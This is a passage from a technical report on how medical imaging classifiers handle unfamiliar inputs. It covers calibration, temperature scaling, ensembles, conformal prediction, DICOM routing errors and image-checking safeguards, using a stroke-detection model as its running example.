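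Pearce and colleagues had even better results with a pretrained network that they adapted separately to satellite, cancer, pet, flower and bean images. Softmax confidence alone distinguished the collection the network was adapted to from the others with an average AUROC of 0.990, and with 0.984 when that collection was the cancer images. A statistical model of the network's features distinguished them almost perfectly, so they conclude that pretraining largely eliminated the overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images.

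In a recent experiment with much less encouraging results, Shah fine-tuned a smaller network, also pretrained on everyday photographs, to recognise apple-leaf diseases. Its softmax confidence separated leaves from textures with an AUROC of 0.775, but the AUROC was only 0.482 for cars and 0.415 for flowers. A value below 0.5 means that, when a leaf image is paired with an unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar one more often gets the higher confidence. The paper also reports 0.58 for flowers. Since 0.415 and 0.58 add up to about 1, one of them may have been calculated with leaves and flowers swapped. Either way, confidence separated flowers from leaves little better than guessing would, and it did no better for cars, although they look nothing like leaves.

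Shah also tested a score based on the raw logits, which gave 0.516 for cars and 0.404 for flowers, so restoring the overall level that the softmax discards made almost no difference. The distance between an image's features and those of the nearest training leaves gave 0.81 for flowers. The encoder had therefore kept much of the difference between flowers and leaves, but the last layer had failed to turn it into lower confidence, so feature overlap cannot have been the main problem for flowers.

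When Shah trained the network with a separate sigmoid for each class, the AUROC rose to 0.751 for cars and 0.794 for flowers, without any foreign images in the training data. The study is a preprint by one researcher on one plant dataset. The two networks differ in their training as well as their output, so the sigmoids alone may not explain the whole rise. The study is still a counterexample to the general claim that pretraining makes confidence fall for unfamiliar images.

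An example from medical text shows that high scores are not limited to ReLU networks or to images. Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka (2026), in *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction*, trained BERT, a transformer, to mark biomarkers in clinical notes. "ER" can stand for oestrogen receptor, a biomarker in breast cancer, or for emergency room. In a sentence about a patient admitted to the ER with chest pain, the model marked "ER" as a biomarker with a probability of 0.999.

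Jiwani and colleagues found that filtering out low-probability answers was unreliable, so they trained a second model that also used the probabilities of the surrounding words. This second model removed 50% to 90% of the false positives across their models. They attribute the inflated scores to the softmax, but convolutional networks use the same final step, so the comparison does not show that transformers are worse. The two meanings of "ER" are also more like an unlisted diagnosis on a proper head CT than like a knee radiograph, because the input is of the right kind but the model has no category for what it means.

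## What the probability refers to, and where calibration stops

A doctor sees that the stroke model has given an image a score of 0.95 and concludes that the patient probably has a stroke. The conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The model's stroke score for this image is 0.95.
2. Among images from the model's training source, about 95% of those with a score of 0.95 show a stroke.
3. This image comes from that source, and one of the listed answers is true of it.

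Developers can check whether diagnoses scored at 95% are correct about 95% of the time by comparing scores with diagnoses on images they kept out of training, and they can often correct the scores if they are wrong. But that check uses only images from the training source, so it can't show that a doctor's image comes from that source. If a model that classifies head CTs as infarct, haemorrhage or normal is given a knee radiograph, the 95% figure doesn't apply to the patient, because the image isn't from the training source. If the model is given a head CT with a fractured skull and no stroke, none of its three classes is correct.

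### The full probability

Let $F$ stand for "familiar", meaning that the image $x$ comes from the training source and that one of the listed answers is right. At best, the model's output is an estimate of $P(\text{stroke}\mid x, F)$. The doctor wants $P(\text{stroke}\mid x)$, without the condition. Probability theory connects the two by averaging over both possibilities:

$$P(\text{stroke}\mid x) = P(\text{stroke}\mid x, F)\,q + P(\text{stroke}\mid x, \text{not } F)\,(1-q)$$

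Here $q = P(F\mid x)$ is the probability that the image is familiar. The network provides an estimate of $P(\text{stroke}\mid x, F)$ and nothing else on the right-hand side. Suppose that it returns 0.95, and that 5% of patients with unfamiliar images have a stroke. The answer then depends heavily on $q$:

| Probability that the image is familiar | Calculation | Probability of stroke |
|---|---|---|
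| 1.00 | 0.95 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 | 0.14 |

The 5% is invented, and the real figure would depend on where the unfamiliar images came from. If they were MRI slices from a ward where half the patients had had a stroke, the probability in the last row would be about 0.55. An unfamiliar image therefore removes the reason for believing the 0.95 without making a stroke unlikely, and the doctor has to rely on whatever else is known about the patient.

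Bayes' rule shows what someone would need to know to work out $q$. Writing $U$ for "unfamiliar", the odds that an image is familiar are

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{P(F)}{P(U)} \times \frac{p(x\mid F)}{p(x\mid U)}$$

Suppose that 99% of the images a hospital sends to the model are familiar. If an image like $x$ is 10 times as common among unfamiliar images as among familiar ones, $q$ is still 0.91. If it is 1,000 times as common, $q$ drops to 0.09.

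The difficult term is $p(x\mid U)$, the distribution of all the images that people might send by mistake. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that even a perfect model of the training images cannot replace it. In their one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow an identical curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, but 2 is about 7 times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times as common among familiar inputs as among unfamiliar ones. Rarity in the training data therefore helps estimate $q$ only when combined with some assumption about what the unfamiliar images look like.

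### What calibration means

Calibration is the technical name for the agreement between scores and frequencies that the doctor relies on. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it for a predicted class $\hat{Y}$, a true class $Y$ and a confidence $\hat{P}$:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. To measure how far a real model departs from this, researchers usually sort its predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

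$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

This is the expected calibration error (ECE), where $n$ is the total number of predictions. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

The probability in the definition refers to a particular population of images and labels, so the same model, with the same weights, can be calibrated in one population and not in another. For example, if 950 of 1,000 familiar images with a stroke score of 0.95 show a stroke, the model is calibrated at that score. If unfamiliar images with the same score replace 200 of these, and 5% of the new patients have a stroke, there are 760 strokes among the familiar images and 10 among the unfamiliar ones. A score of 0.95 then goes with a stroke in 77% of cases, as in the second row of the table.

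Even within one population, calibration is an average. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 99% of the time on one scanner and 91% of the time on another. If each scanner contributes half of these answers, the model is calibrated at 0.95 overall but not on either scanner. A model that ignores the image can also be calibrated, like the one in the earlier example that gave every case a score of 0.05 because 5% of the cases had the disease.

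### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues made calibration a standard concern in deep learning by showing that the larger networks of the time were often overconfident. A 110-layer network trained on 100 classes of small photographs had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for an older network with five layers. They tried several corrections, and the simplest generally worked best on images. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

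$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images kept out of training, without changing the network's weights. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them apart. In the earlier example, the logits of 1.2, 0.3 and 4.1 gave "normal" a probability of 0.93. With $T = 2$, that probability falls to 0.72, but "normal" is still the model's answer. For the 110-layer network, adjusting this single number cut the ECE to 1.26%.

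Temperature scaling is older than Guo and colleagues realised. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to a test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958 for checking yes/no predictions. They also prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class. One of their warnings matters for small medical datasets. If the network makes no errors on the images used to fit $T$, the best temperature is zero, which makes every answer completely certain. They suggest avoiding this by keeping $T$ at 1 or above.

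Guo and colleagues assume that the images used for training, for fitting $T$ and for testing all come from the same distribution. Temperature scaling therefore improves the 95% figure for familiar images without providing any information about $q$. With two classes, it cannot help to separate familiar from unfamiliar images either. If $m$ is the difference between the two logits, the confidence after scaling is

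$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{T}\right)$$

which rises with $|m|$ whatever the value of $T$. Suppose a head CT has a margin of 2.94 and a knee radiograph a margin of 4. Their confidences are 0.95 and 0.98 before scaling, and 0.81 and 0.88 with $T = 2$. The knee still has the higher confidence. Since every pair of images keeps its order, the AUROC for separating the two groups stays exactly the same, and any warning threshold on the new confidence flags the same images as some threshold on the old one.

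With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two images gets the higher confidence. If one image's top logit leads the others by 2 and 10, and another's leads both others by 3, their confidences are 0.88 and 0.91 at $T = 1$, but 0.59 and 0.51 at $T = 4$. But developers fit $T$ to familiar images, so the procedure doesn't favour changes that would make unfamiliar images stand out.

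### A calibrated model at another hospital

A change of hospital can make a classifier poorly calibrated, even when it was trained on the same kind of image and the same diagnoses. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on 191,027 frontal chest radiographs from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. Each network had a sigmoid output for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and another for pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). Zhang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each output on 202 other CheXpert images, then applied the networks and temperatures, unchanged, to 1,835 radiographs from a different collection, MIMIC-CXR, leaving out cases with an uncertain label.

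The networks were worse at recognising the diseases on MIMIC-CXR than on CheXpert. Their AUROC for separating images with and without the disease fell from 0.914–0.935 on CheXpert to 0.810–0.855 on MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the calibration results on MIMIC-CXR, before and after temperature scaling.

| Network and finding | Temperature | ECE before → after | Mean confidence in wrong answers, before → after |
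|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.833 → 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.721 → 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 → 0.046 | 0.791 → 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 → 0.105 | 0.702 → 0.741 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases. This was inevitable because all four temperatures were below 1. Dividing the logits by such a number moves them further from zero, which raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike without changing the answers. The ECE column is more informative. On CheXpert the networks seemed underconfident, so the fitting procedure raised their confidence, but this did not consistently improve ECE on MIMIC-CXR. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1, which would have left all four outputs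 unchanged.

Calibration does not always get worse at a new hospital. For ResNet-50 and pleural effusion, the ECE before scaling rose from 0.100 on CheXpert to 0.181 on MIMIC-CXR, but for pneumothorax it fell from 0.080 to 0.022. Zhang and colleagues think it fell because pneumothorax was more common in MIMIC-CXR (5.9% against 3.5%), which offset the network's underconfidence. If 3.5% is the rate among the 202 images, they included only about seven cases of pneumothorax, so both the CheXpert results and the temperatures are unreliable. The study also covers only one pair of collections.

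### Uncertainty about the answer and about the list

A classifier can split its probability evenly between the classes because a head CT is ambiguous or because the image is unlike its training data. Li and colleagues separate label uncertainty, which is doubt about which of the listed classes is correct, from out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the image resembles the training data. They argue that detectors based on a classifier's confidence measure label uncertainty but use it as a proxy for OOD uncertainty.

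Networks trained on everyday photographs show the error in both directions. Familiar photographs containing several objects got uncertain scores because more than one label was correct. Confidence-based scores separated these from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only around 0.6. In the other direction, the network assigned as much confidence to unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as to familiar images, so detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

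Statisticians also distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and this distinction is easy to confuse with the previous one. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the data, which more examples cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the right weights for the model, which more examples can reduce. A blurred lesion mainly causes aleatoric uncertainty. Many researchers hope that an unfamiliar image will show up as epistemic uncertainty, because the training data gave the network little guidance about such images.

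### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods deal with epistemic uncertainty by using many possible sets of weights instead of one. Each set $\mathbf{w}$ counts according to its probability given the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,\mathbf{w})\,p(\mathbf{w}\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\mathbf{w}$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. A popular alternative is the deep ensemble. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as several networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions.

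An ensemble of classifiers can distinguish two cases that a single score of 0.50 would hide. If two members both give an image a stroke score of 0.50, both scores indicate that the signs are ambiguous. If they give another image 0.99 and 0.01, the average is still 0.50, but the members give opposite answers, each with near certainty. Researchers measure the difference with entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split between two answers and 0 for a certain answer. The entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy measures their disagreement, which is 0 bits for the first image and 0.92 bits for the second.

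Ensembles often improve detection of unfamiliar cases. Training puts little constraint on how a network responds to knees, so networks that started from different weights may respond differently. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard among the methods they survey. *Lost in the Folds* (2026), a paper on outlining structures in medical images, notes that they often handle unfamiliar inputs better than Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation and randomly switches off parts of one network. But the gains can be modest. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested five networks on hospital records rather than images, with intensive-care patients as the familiar group and newborns as the unfamiliar one. Disagreement among the networks separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for the highest class probability.

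However, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on engineering simulations, warns that ensemble members with highly correlated solutions disagree little even when their shared prediction is wrong. This is a plausible risk for the stroke model, since five networks trained on the same head CTs may all mistake a bright kneecap for a haemorrhage.

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is different from unfamiliarity with an image. As the number of training images grows, the probable sets of weights narrow towards a single one and epistemic uncertainty disappears, but a model that was never trained on knee radiographs can still be given one. They illustrated this with a Bayesian final layer that sorted photographs into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar ones and approached the performance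 of a non-Bayesian layer.

Their argument is most convincing for a model like that one, in which only the last layer is uncertain and the features are fixed. In a full network, more head CTs might never determine how the weights should respond to a knee, so some disagreement could remain. But another part of the objection holds for any ensemble or Bayesian network. In the integral above, $y$ is always a class on the list, and averaging closed-set predictions gives another closed-set prediction. Disagreement between members can serve as a warning sign, but it does not provide a value for $q$, and developers have to test it on the kinds of unfamiliar image they expect.

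### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set includes the true one. For a chosen error rate $\alpha$, the guarantee is

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for image $X$. In a simple version with $\alpha = 0.10$, the developers take 99 labelled images that the network did not see in training. For each one they compute 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true class, so a high value means that the network did badly. They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest, say 0.80. For a new image, the set then contains every class with a probability of at least 0.20. Probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 give a set with one class, while 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 give a set with two.

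The guarantee holds regardless of the network's quality, but only if the images are exchangeable, meaning that the new image and the 99 others are as likely to arrive in one order as in any other. The new image's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90. An image from another source does not have this equal chance, so the guarantee does not cover it. If the correct diagnosis is unlisted, the prediction set can never contain it, because the set includes only listed classes.

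Without the guarantee, a large set might still serve as a warning. Akhavan Attar and colleagues tested this with their 100-class photograph network, using three standard methods at 90% coverage. Between familiar images and unfamiliar pictures of scenes, the average set grew from 3.17 to 6.18 classes with the first method, from 3.13 to 3.70 with the second, and from 2.87 to 3.78 with the third. The last two increases were too small for a user to notice on a single image. When they also used the overall level of the logits, the sets for scenes grew to 86.76 classes with one method but only to about 5.5 with the other two. A two-class model's largest possible set is "stroke or no stroke", which a doctor could easily take to mean that the head CT is ambiguous.

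Gamble, Faghani and Erickson (2024), in *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning*, trained a network to find five types of haemorrhage inside the skull on head CT slices that three radiologists had labelled. They trained and calibrated it on slices where the radiologists agreed. The method flagged a slice if the prediction set for any region contained more than one type of haemorrhage, or both the presence and the absence of the same type. It flagged 6,837 of the 6,856 slices on which the radiologists disagreed (99.7%) and none of the 1,545 test slices on which they agreed.

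These slices were difficult, but they came from the same collection of head CTs and concerned haemorrhage, which was on the network's list of diagnoses, so the result is evidence about label uncertainty. Gamble and colleagues also chose two of the method's thresholds on the same 1,545 test slices, which may have biased the zero in the method's favour. On scans from other institutions, the network's sensitivity fell from 0.926 to 0.703, and the study didn't report how many of those slices the method flagged. The radiologists had also marked skull fractures, which were not on the network's list, but the study didn't analyse them separately.

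Coverage can fail even when none of the images are unusual. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee failed when the researchers kept the same images but changed how common each diagnosis was. The size of the failure is hard to predict. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which used tables of data rather than images, coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% before the COVID-19 pandemic changed the data, and from 12% to 100% afterwards.

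*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of chronic kidney disease, found that coverage, the share of patients whose true diagnosis was among the answers a model gave, fell from 0.97 to between 0.22 and 0.25 on patients from another source. The target was 0.90. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of those patients, and that answer was wrong for roughly three quarters of them. The study recommends measuring coverage to detect a change in the patients. This requires confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital, and because coverage describes a group of patients, a doctor cannot use it to judge whether a particular image resembles those the model was trained on.

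## The wrong kind of image: a stroke model given something other than a head CT

In most hospitals, software decides which images a diagnostic model receives. Scanners send each examination to the hospital's image archive, called the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which forwards copies to other programs according to a set of rules. A rule for the stroke model might be "forward every CT of the head". Each image is stored in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, with a header containing a list of text fields. The software applies the rule by checking the header and does not examine the picture itself.

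The two most important fields here are Modality, which gives the type of machine, and Body Part Examined. Suppose a patient with a broken knee needs a CT, and the radiographer chooses the scanner's head protocol because its settings show small bone fragments more sharply. The protocol also fills in the header, so the scan enters the archive as a head CT, and the rule sends it to the stroke model.

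This patient is invented, but header errors of this kind do occur. Gueld, Kohnen and colleagues (2002), in *Quality of DICOM header information for image categorization*, found that staff at Aachen University Hospital often used a protocol outside its normal context to get a better image and did not correct the tag by hand. According to *Automated Classification of Body MRI Sequence Type Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, busy MRI technologists may also leave the scanner's default entries in place, so one field can list the brain as the body part while another describes the procedure as an abdominal MRI.

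Wrong images can arrive in other ways too. Patients bring scans from other hospitals, and *Deep Learning–driven classification of external DICOM studies for PACS archiving* notes that these may follow a different naming standard or use a different language. Someone can also upload the wrong file by hand, and a JPEG or PNG has no DICOM header for a rule to test.

*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) lists such routing errors among the common failures that motivated the work. In its example, the PACS sends a scan of another body region to a program for lung tumours. Published error rates mostly cover labelling errors, which are easier to count than misrouted scans.

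### How often the labels are wrong

The error rate that later papers usually cite comes from Aachen. Gueld and colleagues examined image headers from two CT and two MRI scanners, only one of which filled in the Body Part Examined field. They found false entries for 90 of 580 images (15.5%), and for 15.3% of 562 images a year later. *Practical applications of deep learning* cites the 15.3% and warns that such errors hinder systems that automatically route images to a particular algorithm. But the scanners dated from 1995 to 1999, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the field is wrong in hospitals today.

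Raffy, Pambrun and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Body Region Classification of MRI and CT Examinations*, report a much worse result for scans made between 2016 and 2020. The Body Part Examined tag was accurate for only 22.3% of CT studies and 58.3% of MRI studies. An inaccurate tag did not necessarily name the wrong body part, because Raffy and colleagues judged the tag against the whole study, and they note that it often names only one of the regions a scan covers. They also chose studies to represent all body regions evenly, so heads were probably less common than in an emergency department. Several of the authors worked for Change Healthcare, a company that sells imaging software.

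Two studies of plain radiographs found lower rates. In *Self-Supervised Radiograph Anatomical Region Classification*, Langer, Ritter and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise 14 skeletal regions in radiographs from a Munich hospital. The network's prediction differed from the archive label on 328 of 9,746 test images, which a radiologist then reviewed. The archive label was wrong for 116 of them, and another 36 showed none of the 14 regions, making up 1.6% of the test set in total. The true rate could be higher, because the radiologist saw only the disagreements and the network had learned from the same imperfect labels. However, many of the errors confused neighbouring regions, such as the shoulder and the collarbone.

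Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Detection and Correction of DICOM Label Discrepancies*, used a network to check the recorded view of 2,486,502 chest radiographs. They found that 46,512 (1.87%) were side views labeled as frontal.

A wrong label affects the stroke model only if it causes the routing rule to send the model some other image or to withhold a real head CT. None of these studies measured either error separately, so a hospital can't use their rates to estimate how many images other than head CTs its stroke model will receive.

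### What preprocessing removes

When the knee CT reaches the stroke software, its pixel values still have a physical meaning. CT scanners measure how strongly each point in the body weakens X-rays, a quantity written $\mu$, and convert it to Hounsfield units (HU):

$$\text{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu-\mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}}-\mu_{\text{air}}}$$

On this scale, water is 0 and air is −1,000 on every properly adjusted scanner. Brain tissue is around 35, fresh blood around 70, and dense bone above 700.

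Software for finding bleeding needs only a narrow part of this range. In *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023) replaced every value $v$ below −15 with −15 and every value above 100 with 100, then rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1:

$$x = \frac{\min(\max(v,-15),\,100)+15}{115}$$

MRI has no equivalent scale. The same tissue can have a value of 300 on one scan and 1,200 on another, depending on the machine and its settings. Graham and colleagues therefore rescaled each non-CT image by its own lowest and highest values:

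$$x = \frac{v-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}$$

The following table applies these formulas to some typical CT values and to invented values for an MRI slice and a radiograph.

| Image | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Head CT, brain tissue | 35 HU | 0.43 |
| Head CT, fresh blood | 70 HU | 0.74 |
| Knee CT, muscle | 55 HU | 0.61 |
| Knee CT, dense bone | 700 HU | 1.00 |
| Brain MRI with values from 0 to 1,800 | 1,330 | 0.74 |
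| Knee radiograph with values from 0 to 4,095 | 3,030 | 0.74 |

The network receives only the values in the last column. In a head CT, 0.74 indicates material about as dense as fresh blood, but in the other two images it indicates only a fairly bright spot.

If the software applied the CT formula to the MRI slice instead, every value above 100 would become 1 and most of the head would turn into a white shape. Anyone looking at the result would notice this immediately.

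Some preprocessing removes the original scale. To handle both CT and MRI, Raffy and colleagues first limited extreme values, then subtracted the image's mean and divided by twice its standard deviation. Doubling every pixel value or adding 500 to all of them doesn't change the result, because the division cancels the doubling and the subtraction cancels the added 500. This is useful when scanners use different scales, but the original units can no longer be recovered from the pixel values.

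The next step gives every scan the same dimensions. Graham and colleagues cropped each volume, or padded it with zeros, to 176 × 208 × 176 points. A knee CT processed the same way becomes an array of the expected size, with values between 0 and 1 and bright, sharply bordered areas where there is bone.

### Networks for head CT and lung CT given other scans

Graham and colleagues tested how head CT networks respond to such arrays. Their networks segment haemorrhages, marking the points in a 3D scan that belong to a bleed. Unlike the stroke classifier, these networks can return an empty result.

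The unsuitable scans came from ten public collections, which included brain MRI, prostate MRI, and CTs of the lungs and liver. Graham and colleagues took up to 22 scans from each and counted any bleed the networks marked in them as a false positive. They then compared the networks' confidence in these false positives with their confidence in the bleeds they had correctly marked on 47 head CTs. They measured confidence in three ways: softmax probability, agreement among five networks, and agreement among five runs of a network with dropout.

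With all three measures, the confidence scores for false and real bleeds overlapped, so no threshold could separate them. The comparison includes only the bleeds that the networks marked, so it doesn't show what proportion of unsuitable scans produced a false alarm. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan provide some evidence from a lung tumour network, which confidently marked at least one tumour-like region on most unfamiliar scans, including scans of kidney cancer and healthy abdomens.

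Graham and colleagues also altered the 47 head CTs in 15 ways, producing 705 corrupted scans. The alterations imitated imaging artefacts, preprocessing faults and header errors. For example, a wrong orientation in the header could flip a scan, and a wrong scale factor could darken it. All 47 patients had a haemorrhage, so the networks could mark both real and false bleeds. The AUROC in this table is the chance that a real bleed receives higher confidence than a false one.

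| Alteration | Softmax | Five networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Added noise | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Flipped | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Missing slices | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Skull removed | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Background brightness changed | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| All values multiplied by 0.1 or 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Confidence still helped tell real bleeds from false ones when the scans were noisy, flipped or incomplete. But when Graham and colleagues reduced all the brightness values, false bleeds usually received higher confidence than real ones. A radiologist could correct such an image by adjusting the display. The ensemble and the dropout method did little better than softmax on these darkened scans.

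### The COVID-19 classifier and the cats

In a better-known experiment, described in *Probabilistic Neighbourhood Component Analysis*, Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues (2020) trained several classifiers to decide whether a chest radiograph shows COVID-19, then gave them radiographs of shoulders and hands. An ordinary network and a Bayesian one both made highly confident errors, such as classifying a shoulder as COVID-19. The researchers' proposed method, which compares each image with labelled training examples, gave far fewer confident answers.

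The paper also circulated under the title "Can Your AI Differentiate Cats from Covid-19?". *Cats Cured of Covid*, an article on the education site deeplearning.ai, reports that some models are certain that pictures of cats show symptoms of COVID-19. However, the COVID-19 experiments in Mallick and colleagues' July 2020 text used images of shoulders and hands as the unsuitable inputs.

The training set had only 351 images, of which 275 (78%) showed COVID-19. A model that relied only on these proportions would give every image a COVID-19 score of 0.78. This could explain why the models tend to label an image of a shoulder "COVID-19", but not why the score is close to 1. The models were right about 80% of the time on familiar images. If those images had the same mix of cases, always answering "COVID-19" would have done almost as well. The experiment was meant to study models trained on very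 little data. It is therefore good evidence about such models, but weaker evidence about a stroke model trained on thousands of scans.

### Checks on the header and the pixel values

Software can check an image before the stroke model processes it. The simplest check is to require "CT" in the Modality field, which would stop the brain MRI slice and the knee radiograph but not the knee CT. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* found this field consistently present across 151,090 hospital studies, but its entry can still be wrong. Graham and colleagues, who have worked with large clinical collections, warn that DICOM tags can sometimes be misleading.

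Requiring "head" in the Body Part Examined field would not stop the knee scan either, since a wrong entry in that field sent it to the stroke model. The requirement would also block suitable scans. If head CTs in the study by Raffy and colleagues were labelled no better than other CTs, it would have blocked more than three quarters of them. Comparing several fields is safer. If the procedure field mentions a knee, the software can hold the scan for a person to check.

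A check of the pixel values doesn't depend on the labels. A head CT in Hounsfield units normally has air near −1,000 around the patient and bone at several hundred or more. Neither an MRI slice nor a head CT whose values are ten times too small has this pattern. The check has to run before clipping and rescaling, which remove the pattern. A CT of the knee would pass the check because it also contains air, soft tissue and bone.

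### Models that recognise anatomy

The software has to analyse the picture to find out that the knee CT is not a head. Langer and colleagues suggest using their network to confirm that an image shows the right region before another model processes it. The Emory University team that checked the chest radiographs proposes building similar tools into the software that routes images to AI programs. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* describes a model that sorts radiographs into seven categories, including head and extremities, with AUROCs above 0.99.

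Raffy and colleagues trained a model to identify which of 17 body regions a CT slice shows. It recognised 98.7% of head slices and wrongly classified about 0.1% of other slices as heads. Suppose a hospital uses it to check 10,000 CTs sent to the stroke model, 100 of which don't show a head, and that these rates apply to whole scans. The check would stop almost all of the 100, but also about 129 of the 9,900 head CTs. More than half of its alarms would therefore be false, and each false alarm could delay the assessment of a possible stroke. Combining the results from all the slices of a scan should reduce the number of false alarms.

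These anatomy models are also closed-set classifiers, so they have the same weakness as the stroke model. The 36 Munich images that showed none of the 14 regions each still received one of the 14 labels. An anatomy check can reject an image of another region on its list, but it may assign any of its labels to an image of something outside that list. It also can't replace the Modality check, because a brain MRI also shows a head.

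Graham and colleagues avoided a fixed list by training a model on head CTs alone to estimate how typical a scan is. It separated normal head CTs from all ten collections of unsuitable scans with an AUROC of 1.00. For head CTs with left and right reversed, the AUROC was only 0.55, because a mirrored head looks much like any other. The reversal may not affect a stroke score, but a report of which side the stroke is on would be wrong. The header may not help, since up to half of the roughly 500,000 radiographs taken each year at one practice lacked a properly recorded side, according to *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*.

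The table gives the expected result of three checks for different inputs, assuming that the Modality field is correct.

| Input | Modality field | Raw pixel values | Anatomy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee radiograph | Stop | Stop | Usually stop |
| Brain MRI slice | Stop | Stop | Pass |
| Knee CT labelled as a head | Pass | Pass | Usually stop |
| Head CT with values ten times too small | Pass | Stop | Uncertain |
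| Mirrored head CT | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Head CT with a skull fracture | Pass | Pass | Pass |

### BoneXpert's search for a hand

BoneXpert, the bone-age program that can reject unsuitable images, checks the image as part of measuring bone age. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* describes how the program looks for 21 tubular bones in a hand radiograph. It discards any bone whose shape or density doesn't match what it learned from bones without severe abnormalities. It then estimates an age from each remaining bone and discards any bone whose estimate differs too much from the average. The permitted difference is 2.4 years for bone ages above seven and shrinks steadily to 1.2 years at birth.

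If fewer than eight bones remain, BoneXpert reports "hand not found" and gives no age. It also rejects images that are too sharp or too blurred, and images of nearly mature hands in which it cannot use the radius, a forearm bone.

The developers applied these rules to 14,036 hand radiographs. The eight-bone rule rejected 59 of them, or 0.4%. Another 80 were rejected for being too sharp and four for lacking a usable radius, for a total of 143, or 1.0%. The exact limit of eight made little difference, since 96.3% of the images had at least 19 accepted bones and only 29 images had between eight and ten.

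All of these images showed hands, so the 0.4% measures only how often the program rejects a hand. The paper states that BoneXpert rejects shoulders, chests and images with an inverted grey scale, but it gives no success rate for unsuitable images. It does link to a website where readers can try their own. The 14,036 radiographs were also part of the program's training data, and one co-author, Thodberg, works for Visiana, which makes BoneXpert.

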